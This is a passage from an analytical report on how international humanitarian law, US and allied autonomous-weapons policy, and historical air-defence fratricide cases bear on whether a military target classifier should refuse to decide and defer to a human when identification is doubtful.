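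These detailed rules mostly don't apply to the warship and the silent aircraft, because Article 49(3) limits them to fighting, whether on land, at sea or in the air, that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, in keeping with other international law. An airliner is still a civilian object under that other law. The San Remo Manual, a non-binding restatement of naval law that experts completed in 1994, also contains a presumption that, in case of doubt, an airliner is not in military use. But this presumption doesn't help a crew that is unsure whether the echo is an airliner at all, which is the usual doubt.

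### How much doubt is enough

If any doubt ruled out an attack, almost no attack would be lawful, because a calibrated system hardly ever reaches 100 per cent confidence. The United Kingdom addressed this in another of its 1998 statements, saying that it understands Article 50(1) to apply only when "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the information reasonably available at the time. It added that the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

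The first half of the British statement, or something like it, is hard to avoid. The second half is more contentious because it lets danger to the commander's own side weigh against the presumption, much as the harm from a missed threat does when thresholds are set. Article 50(1) contains no such exception. But the statement also requires the commander to conform with the rest of the Protocol, so danger to the troops can't excuse a failure to verify.

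According to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so its text bound neither of them when the missiles hit Minab. Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it.

Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as legally required, binds all of these countries. Lawyers widely agree that it includes the duty to verify, but they disagree about whether it includes the presumption. In a 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concluded that doubt about a person calls for a careful assessment, and that forces may not automatically attack anyone who looks dubious. This rule is weaker than Article 50(1) because it leaves open what forces must do if doubt remains after the assessment.

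The 2015 edition of the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual said that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision instead tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

The revised manual changes the default for an object nobody knows anything about. Suppose a drone crew sees two lorries, one that nobody has examined and one on which the reports conflict. Under the revised manual, the unexamined lorry is clearly protected. For the other, a commander must judge whether contradictory information "indicates" a military objective, and the word gives little guidance on how strong the indication must be.

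### Positive identification and the dispute over a number

Rules of engagement turn these duties into orders. The card that US ground forces carried in Iraq in 2003 required positive identification before an attack, and defined it as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier who lacked positive identification was to contact the next higher commander and defer the decision to them.

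The definition of positive identification concerns lawful targets, so a "hostile" label from a classifier does not meet it. A government can also demand more than the law does, as the United States did with its near-certainty rule for drone strikes. The New York Times reported in 2021 that Trump-era rules for some countries still required near certainty that women and children would not be harmed, but accepted reasonable certainty for adult men. Officials therefore treated the two phrases as different levels of confidence without saying what the levels were.

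The simplest argument for a number is that two officers may both report reasonable certainty when one means 70 per cent and the other 95. Software strengthens the argument because a program needs a threshold and testers need something to test against. A number also lets planners estimate how many mistakes a standard would allow across many targets. If the identification of each of 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran had been exactly 95 per cent certain, planners should have expected 50 mistakes, or 300 at 70 per cent.

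Courts have preferred to ask what was reasonable. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked in 2003 whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), argue that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the circumstances. A soldier under fire shouldn't have to meet the same numerical threshold as a planner choosing a building to attack next month.

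That is a good objection to a single number, but a commander could issue a table of thresholds. A harder problem is that the confidence figures may be unreliable. The overconfident Air Force program would have passed a threshold of 85 per cent, although most of its answers were wrong. Even with reliable figures, a planner who stops gathering evidence at 95 per cent confidence, when another image was available within the hour, has met the threshold but may not have done everything feasible to verify the target. So a numerical threshold makes sense as a minimum for software and as a check on what "reasonable certainty" means in practice, but it can't replace the duty to verify.

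### The US directive on autonomous weapons

No public US policy requires a person to approve every shot. Military officers have sometimes thought otherwise, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrects a colonel who claimed in 2021 that such a requirement existed. The governing document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), broader human decisions about where and how to use a weapon may satisfy that standard.

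One clause comes close to a duty to defer. It requires testing, training and procedures that give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered only time. It also required systems to "seek" operator input, whereas the 2023 version requires them to "obtain" it. The new wording is stricter, because a weapon that requests input and gets no reply has sought it but not obtained it. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon must stop. Another change made the policy less strict. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, points out that the measures once had to "ensure" this behaviour and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" in it. The softer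 requirement is arguably more realistic, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon behaves.

The clause applies when a weapon cannot stay within its constraints, not when the target is in doubt. It would not stop a weapon that mistook a bus for an army lorry at 99 per cent confidence, as long as the weapon stayed within the permitted area and time. But the constraints can include any "operational" ones, so a commander could demand two recent and independent observations of each target, in line with the two-part rule for deferring. A weapon that couldn't get them would then have to stop or ask. The directive allows such a rule but does not require it.

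Other parts of the directive offer a little guidance. Operators must get an interface they can readily understand and "transparent feedback on system status", which is hard to reconcile with a display that hides low confidence. The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists jamming, spoofing, degraded communications and unanticipated situations among the possible causes of unintended attacks. All of these leave a classifier with poor data.

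Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they engage only materiel targets, but they must still meet the clause on stopping or asking. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the directive for allowing waivers of the senior review and for leaving key terms ambiguous. Enforcement may matter more than wording. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing.

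The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update is to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", a phrase that concerns who controls a system and does not directly address how it handles doubt. According to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, a law firm's analysis, the update could radically change US policy. The deadline was 3 September, and no new version appears to have been publicly reported since.

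NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of the US military's targeting doctrine that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, according to the doctrine, a human initiates the actions. The document also warns against over-reliance on AI and holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever tool they use. Letting AI initiate attacks would make a classifier's refusal much more important, because a hesitant operator who was only monitoring would let the attack go ahead by doing nothing, whereas an attack now cannot start until a person acts.

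### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disagreed over some of these questions. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that Anthropic's contract had barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace this restriction and one other with permission for "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the Pentagon moved to blacklist it from defence contracts, and the company sued.

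Anthropic argued that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that a human should make the final decision to use force. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth maintained that the company must allow every use the Pentagon considers lawful. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

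The best case for the Pentagon is that authority over attacks belongs with commanders, who, unlike suppliers, answer for them under the law and under orders from an elected government. A force that plans around a tool also needs to know that its maker won't withdraw it during a war. According to Mondaq's summary, the June memorandum directs agencies to use contract clauses that prevent any company from disabling or degrading a system they rely on.

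The best argument for Anthropic is that a use is lawful only if the commander can judge the target properly, and the maker may know better than the commander where a model fails. The AgentAbstain tests give this some support, since even the best model often misjudged when to act and when to hold back, although none of the tasks involved weapons. But ships have for decades carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles without any language model, so evidence about Claude can't show that every autonomous weapon is unreliable.

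In May the Pentagon largely got its terms from eight other companies, which agreed to "lawful operational use" of their models. Neither the Pentagon's terms nor Anthropic's would require a model to withhold an answer. Anthropic's restriction would keep Claude from acting on its own label, but a person could still approve a wrong label that Claude had given with high confidence.

### NATO, the United Kingdom and the UN talks

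NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. One of them, governability, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This ability is useful after something has visibly gone wrong. But a classifier that gives an unfamiliar object the nearest label with high confidence is working as designed, so the principle may not cover this error.

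The United Kingdom's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Joint Service Publication 936, which followed in November 2024, sets out how the Ministry of Defence should put its AI principles into practice. "Context-appropriate" is as vague as "appropriate" in the US directive. It can mean that a person approves each target, or only that someone decided hours earlier where to send the weapon.

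Talks on a treaty on autonomous weapons have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already covers mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that before the convention's review conference in November 2026, government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

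About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties could have blocked such rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and cited the 163 states that had called for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

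The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. Depending on how a treaty defined "unpredictable", the ban might cover a weapon whose makers can't say how its classifier treats objects outside the training data. If the classifier reliably refused to classify such objects, that would help to show that the weapon was predictable. The ban is still only a proposal, and existing law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others.

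### Whether the duty reaches the classifier

Existing law arguably already requires a classifier to refuse to decide when in doubt. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, they may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, and only its sensors can reveal that a vehicle is an ambulance. Article 57(2)(b) says that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if this becomes apparent, and does not specify who must notice. If the weapon cannot stop, nobody can carry out the duty. Article 36 of the Protocol also obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. On this reading, a weapon that must label every object and fires on some of those labels should fail the review for use among civilians.

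The opposing reading is that the law binds people, and a classifier is an instrument like binoculars. A commander can deal with doubt before the launch by choosing a place and time with no civilians nearby. Navies have long used missiles that home in on the strongest echo and can't decline a target. If the law required a reject option, many of those missiles would have been unlawful, and states have never accepted that. Article 57 also fits this view, because it requires commanders to do what is feasible and leaves the method to them.

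The second reading describes the texts more accurately. No binding rule obliges a classifier, as such, to defer. But this reading depends on the commander having some other way to deal with doubt, which isn't always the case. A missile fired at a warship in empty sea may need no reject option. When a drone searches a town for an hour and picks its own targets, a reject option is the commander's only means of acting on doubt that arises after launch, so the duties to verify and to suspend become design requirements for that weapon. With a decision aid, the duty stays with the person using it, and the display needs to show that person when the evidence is thin or contradictory.

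A state's legal review is the natural place to check this. Reviewers could ask what the system does with an object it can't identify and, if it has no option to refuse a decision, whether the limits on area and time make up for that. They may have to work fast. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under a memo on counter-drone systems Hegseth signed in September 2026, lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Commanders are also to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the systems. The memo covers approval to field the systems and does not change the rules for firing.

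The provisions on doubt restrict attacks and never require one, so a ship's crew that holds fire on an aircraft it can't identify doesn't breach them, even if the aircraft then sinks the ship. Article 58 does give some weight to missed threats, because it requires the parties to protect civilians under their own control from the dangers of military operations, as far as is feasible. If an air-defence system guards a city and its classifier can't decide whether an object is a missile, civilians may die whether the system fires or not.

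## Cases in air defence: firing in error and failing to fire

Air-defence crews have shot down an airliner and several friendly aircraft. They have also held fire, or had no chance to fire, while an attacker approached and killed people around them. Inquiries into most of these cases show what data the crews had, what they identified the object as and whether they could have waited.

### USS Gettysburg and the returning jets

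Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, two US Navy F/A-18s were about to land on the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of USS Gettysburg, the cruiser in charge of the carrier group's air defence, mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser fired a missile at each jet. The two people in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), the crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

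The crew had good reason to expect missiles. The group had carried out its first attack on Houthi positions hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded sooner than the crew expected. An official quoted in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time.

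The Navy published a heavily redacted version of its investigation in December 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The summary doesn't mention equipment, but the full investigation gives it a much larger role.

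### What the cruiser's crew could not see

The IFF system had been failing for weeks. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), citing the investigation, reports that the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven failures a day in the week before the shootdown. Five more occurred in the last five hours, and the ship didn't report them to the group's command. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes descriptions of several faults. The display sometimes showed stale IFF data or omitted encrypted replies, and the system sometimes failed to match IFF data with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships and aircraft share radar measurements.

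Link 16 was unreliable too. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) puts that evening's outage between about 18:00 and just after 21:00 GMT, so the link had been back for more than two hours when the crew fired. But the investigation also lists a "PPLI issue" among the ship's defects. PPLI messages report a jet's own position and identity, so the crew might not have seen those reports even with the link working.

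Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* in early 2025 that PPLI and IFF messages had become stuck in the ship's command software, which had faults that nobody had disclosed to the crew. He also wrote that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16, which would be a separate cause. Eyer named no sources and wrote months before the Navy published its findings. A Navy officer has since given his first explanation some support by telling reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

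The crew also had less radar data than usual. One of the cruiser's helicopters was landing, so the crew reduced radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. With better coverage, the crew might have followed the jets continuously and known that they had been flying with the group all evening.

According to The Washington Times (2025), the shift also changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault. To them, a missing reply looked like evidence about the aircraft rather than a possible result of the fault.

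They also thought every friendly aircraft had landed. The aircraft from the attack on Yemen had landed, but some jets on air-defence patrol, the tankers and the radar aircraft were still flying. The group had moved extra jets to air defence at short notice, which surprised the cruiser's captain. According to Shukla, the crew had only a couple of printed slides from the planning briefing, which did not include the plan for those patrols. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, so its crew had little experience of how the carrier's aircraft came and went.

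### From "unknown" to missile

Air Force Times reports that the system initially tagged the jets' tracks "unknown" instead of "friendly", which is roughly what a classifier would output if it refused to decide. The crew themselves then misidentified the jets as missiles.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that four in ten objects approaching the carrier are hostile and the rest are friendly aircraft. If friendly aircraft fail to answer IFF one time in 20, a silent object has a 93 per cent chance of being hostile. If a fault makes half of them fail to answer, the chance drops to 57 per cent. With the costs used earlier for a crew that can't defer, an attack is justified only above 91 per cent. The crew would therefore fire on a silent object if it trusted its IFF, but not if it knew of the fault.

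The flight path was also evidence. Shukla puts the first jet at 300 knots and 2,000 feet when the crew fired. Anti-ship cruise missiles usually approach much faster and lower. If one in ten missiles would look like this on the display, compared with eight in ten aircraft coming in to land, the probability of a missile falls from 57 per cent to 14.

Even if the crew had allowed for the IFF fault and the flight path, their belief that all the aircraft had landed could still have misled them. If they thought that only one approaching object in 100 was friendly, the probability of "hostile" would still be 96 per cent. A classifier with the same prior would have made the same mistake with high confidence. To avoid it, the classifier would have needed a current list of the aircraft still in the air, which the carrier could have supplied.

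### Whether the crew could have waited

The crew detected the two tracks at 23:23 GMT and fired the first missile one or two minutes later. The second followed after about 40 seconds. That left little time for analysis, but a radio call would have been enough. The first jet, which the cruiser shot down, had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, who were in the same group as the cruiser.

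The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. Others in the group had already noticed that something was wrong, although forty seconds seems a very short time to stop a shot. The group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on what the crew had identified as a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser, did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

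This delay was dangerous because the group used "command by negation", under which a subordinate commander may act unless a superior says no. The cruiser's crew announced over the radio that they were engaging. The War Zone, citing the investigation, reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, and Eyer writes that at least one person said on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was a friend. But no superior overruled the crew in time. Because the default was to follow the subordinate's plan, a superior who was unsure and said nothing let the attack go ahead.

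Eyer describes a similar default on the ship itself. When a group is under attack, he writes, its ships are supposed to shoot down anything not positively identified as friendly, including targets labelled "unknown". As a safeguard, the missile system automatically challenges a target before launch and blocks the shot if it gets a valid encrypted reply. But it relies on the same IFF equipment, so a fault that stops the crew from recognising a friendly aircraft can also disable the safeguard.

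According to Business Insider, the investigation found that the decisions to shoot were "wrong when measured across the totality of information available" to the captain. It also found that he had poor awareness of the situation and that his team couldn't help him regain it. Because a captain can't use information that never reaches him, the first finding makes more sense as a judgement on the whole group, and the investigators said that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

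### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used.

The ship's recordings, which Navy investigators examined afterwards, showed the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. But one operator reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s, and others in the control room called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought the operator's equipment had probably picked up the code from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas.

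Nobody has fully explained the reports of a descent. One later theory is that they came from a mix-up over track numbers. When the system merged two ships' reports, it gave the airliner's track a new number, and the old number went to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data, but for the US aircraft instead of the airliner.

The captain had planned to shoot when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about half that distance. He had learned of it a little under four minutes before he fired. In that time the crew radioed warnings, several of them on a military frequency that an airliner couldn't hear. They also checked an airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which had left late. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft. Waiting brought in more reports, but some were false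 and made the aircraft seem more dangerous.

The investigators found no culpable conduct, given the information the captain had, the short time and his belief that his ship was in danger. The Navy applied a stricter test to the captain of the Gettysburg, judging him on all the information available to him. Under that test, the recordings from the ship in this case would have counted heavily against the decision to fire.

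### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down two allied aircraft. On the night of 22 March, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Between these incidents, the pilot of a US F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the jet.

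The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, so its operators thought they were the target. The US investigation concluded that the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. A British inquiry also criticised the rules of engagement and the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles. The battery lacked communications equipment that would have given its crew a fuller picture of the air traffic around it.

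Shukla argues that the crew could have waited and that waiting would probably have helped, because the system might have reclassified the Tornado or another source might have identified it. Nobody expected Iraqi anti-radiation missiles in that area, so one was very unlikely even before the system applied the label. The argument for firing is that a real missile could have killed the operators while they waited. Training also pushed them towards firing. Shukla quotes a Patriot platoon leader who said that crowded, unrealistic exercises taught crews to "just react".

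The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record and published a summary in 2005. It found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly and that Patriot units hadn't shared enough information with the rest of the air-defence network. It also faulted the way crews operated the system, using largely automatic procedures suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

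With those numbers, even a classifier that mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The Board recommended giving operators more control. That helps only if they have evidence besides the system's label, because otherwise they have little reason to doubt the label.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in an apparent case of friendly fire. No official investigation appears to have published its findings, so it isn't clear how the Kuwaiti operators classified the jets or what evidence they had.

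Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* says that the operators followed their procedures correctly but lacked the shared air picture those procedures assumed. This is plausible and resembles the Defense Science Board's criticism from 2005, but it comes from a commentary, not an inquiry. A version at Defense.info (2026) adds that IBCS, a US command system that combines data from different radars, would probably have prevented the losses. But the Gettysburg also had modern data links, and nobody can judge the claim about IBCS without knowing whether the network lacked the jets' identities or the operators overlooked them.

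### USS Stark and Tower 22

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had known about the aircraft for several minutes. A US radar plane had sent the crew its track and correctly identified it as Iraqi.

Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and its aircraft often flew over the Gulf to attack shipping. The crew therefore treated the Mirage as routine. They correctly identified its type and nationality but misjudged what the pilot would do. Iraq later said the pilot had mistaken the frigate for an Iranian ship, so the attack may have resulted from a misidentification.

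According to the Navy's inquiry, the rules of engagement allowed the captain to defend his ship. While the Mirage approached, the crew did little to find out more or to prepare. Short of firing, they could have radioed the pilot earlier, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, or switched its last-ditch gun from standby to automatic. They sent two radio warnings at about the time of the launch, which was too late.

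The attack also affected later decisions. The Navy stressed afterwards that captains in the Gulf didn't have to wait for an opponent to shoot first. Less than 14 months after the attack, the captain of the Vincennes fired at an airliner.

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, and killed three soldiers. The first press reports cited officials who thought the troops might have mistaken it for a US drone returning to the base at about the same time. Within days, press accounts of a preliminary military assessment reported instead that the drone had probably flown too low to be detected. The base reportedly had equipment to jam drones but nothing to shoot them down.

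The remedy depends on which account is correct. If the troops mistook the drone for their own, they accepted the label "friend" without enough evidence. A valid IFF reply would have been evidence about that particular drone, while an expected arrival time only suggested that a friendly drone might be near. If nobody detected the drone, there was no track to classify, and the base needed a better sensor.

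### Where deferring would have helped

| Case | Useful evidence | Missing or wrong | Identity assigned | Time to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Speed, height, contact with the carrier | IFF, PPLI, list of aircraft in the air | Unknown, then cruise missile | Enough, according to the investigation |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Steady climb, civilian code | False reports of a military code and a descent | F-14 fighter | Under four minutes, partly used |
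| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Radar track, low prior for such missiles | IFF, contact with other units | Anti-radiation missile | Probably enough |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Possibly a shared air picture | Not public | Not public |
| Stark, 1987 | Type, nationality, approach towards the ship | The pilot's intention | Iraqi fighter, not a threat | Several minutes, little used |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Disputed | Possibly any detection at all | Friendly drone, or none | Unclear |

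Of these cases, the Tornado shootdown is the one a deferring classifier would have been most likely to prevent. The false label came from software, the evidence for it was weak, and the two-part rule proposed earlier would have required a second, independent observation. A missing IFF reply shouldn't have counted as one, because the aircraft's own equipment may have failed. A battery following this rule would sometimes lose time against a real anti-radiation missile, but that was a reasonable risk in an area where nobody expected such missiles.

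The Gettysburg's display already showed "unknown", so deferring would have needed more than a new classifier. The crew needed to see the reason for the label, such as "IFF unreliable: five failures in five hours". They also needed an order to call the carrier before firing at an unknown track that lacked the speed and height of a missile. A classifier that tracked the condition of its own sensors could well have prevented the shootdown if that order had been in place, but otherwise the crew might have fired anyway.

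A classifier might also have helped the Vincennes, because it would have taken the civilian code and the climb directly from the system instead of from what people called out. An alert that the recorded data contradicted the operators' reports would have been especially useful. But the captain would have had to believe it over his own crew during a gun battle. The correct height was already available on the ship's displays, so better output alone may not have been enough.

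The option to refuse to decide would probably have changed nothing for the Stark. A classifier of type and allegiance could have correctly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi Mirage with high confidence. If it had refused to decide and the default was to hold fire, the crew would have acted as they did. A separate warning about the aircraft's approach might have helped, but that is a judgement of threat rather than identity. At Tower 22, a system that required specific evidence before labelling an aircraft "friend" could have raised the alarm, but only if a sensor had detected the drone.

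### Why the cases give no error rate

These cases are well known because people died or the military lost expensive aircraft. They don't show how often crews misidentify what they see, or which of the two errors is more common.

The Patriot figures depend heavily on what one counts. Two shootdowns in 41,000 allied sorties is about 0.005 per cent. If the batteries engaged nine missiles and two allied aircraft, 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. Neither figure is the classifier's error rate, because many sorties never came near a Patriot, while others may have passed several batteries.

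Choosing cases by outcome also exaggerates the importance of whatever went wrong beforehand. At eleven failures a day, the Gettysburg's IFF failed about 77 times in the week before the shootdown, but its crew shot at friendly aircraft on only one night. Neither that night nor the others alone would show how much IFF failures raise the risk of a shootdown. To estimate that, the Navy would have to compare many nights with and without failures, including how many friendly aircraft approached the ship and how the crew identified each one.

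Misidentifications that cause no damage are easy to leave out of such a count. In February 2024 a German warship targeted a US Reaper drone by mistake, and Business Insider reports that the ship's missiles missed because of a technical malfunction. The drone was misidentified just as the Gettysburg's targets were. On the night the Gettysburg fired, its crew also misidentified a third jet, which landed without being fired at.

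## Passing the undecided case to a person

When a classifier abstains from labeling a track, an operator usually has to decide instead. This helps only if the operator has time to look into the case, can get information the classifier didn't have, and is free to refuse an attack. Most people would be guessing if they had only two seconds and the same blurred image that the classifier couldn't label.

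Conditions that impair a sensor often impair human sight too. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a study in which twelve military police soldiers took part in live-fire scenarios wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification aid that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable. The amount of light significantly affected the results. In haze, a ship's operator may gain little from studying the camera picture for longer, but a radio call could settle the case.

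Whether staff are free to refuse an algorithm's recommendation depends mostly on their orders. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that standard procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Staff who follow such procedures aren't biased, but their review adds nothing.

### If nobody answers in time

Some weapon systems act only when a person approves, and others act unless a person stops them. Suppose a classifier labels 100 approaching tracks "unknown", and 10 of them are hostile. The operator has time to review 60, with the same share of hostile ones, and judges 95 per cent of them correctly. The system's default decides the other 40:

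| Default | Harmless attacked | Hostile left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on approval | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Act unless stopped | 38.7 | 0.3 |

The operator does exactly the same work in both rows. The 36 extra attacks on harmless objects come from tracks that nobody looked at.

Acting by default can still be the better choice. If 95 of the 100 tracks were hostile, as in a missile attack far from any air route, a system that waited for approval would leave 38 of the unreviewed missiles alone, while one that acted unless stopped would attack two harmless objects. If one wrongful attack is as bad as ten missed threats, as assumed earlier, acting by default gives the better result. Designers can mix the two defaults, for example by letting a system act on "hostile" unless stopped but requiring approval for "unknown".

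If silence counts as consent, the system can't tell whether an operator agrees or is busy with another track. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. An operator might therefore let through an attack they would not have ordered. The officers who could have overruled the Gettysburg were in this position.

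### Whether people follow wrong advice

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion means relying on it less. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) looked for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised on five images and then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, whose features were partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right.

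Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI changed about 20 per cent. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice images right, barely better than guessing, so it was often sensible to listen to an adviser with supposedly "extensive testing and training". People who did well in practice changed their answers less often.

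In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier images, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. When only trials with wrong advice are counted, the rates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the survey group, according to the team's statistical model.

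The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than bias. The trial counts cast doubt on this. The paper says it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But AI advice appeared in about 45 per cent of trials, so 702 people judging five easier images each would have received it about 1,580 times, whether or not it contradicted them. The paper counts 1,592 trials, and the cadets' figures match in the same way. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer. If so, someone who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would be recorded as averse to algorithms.

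The result for wrong advice looks sounder, but it doesn't prove that military training was the cause. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice images right against 52 per cent for the other students, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The model adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effects of other differences between the two groups.

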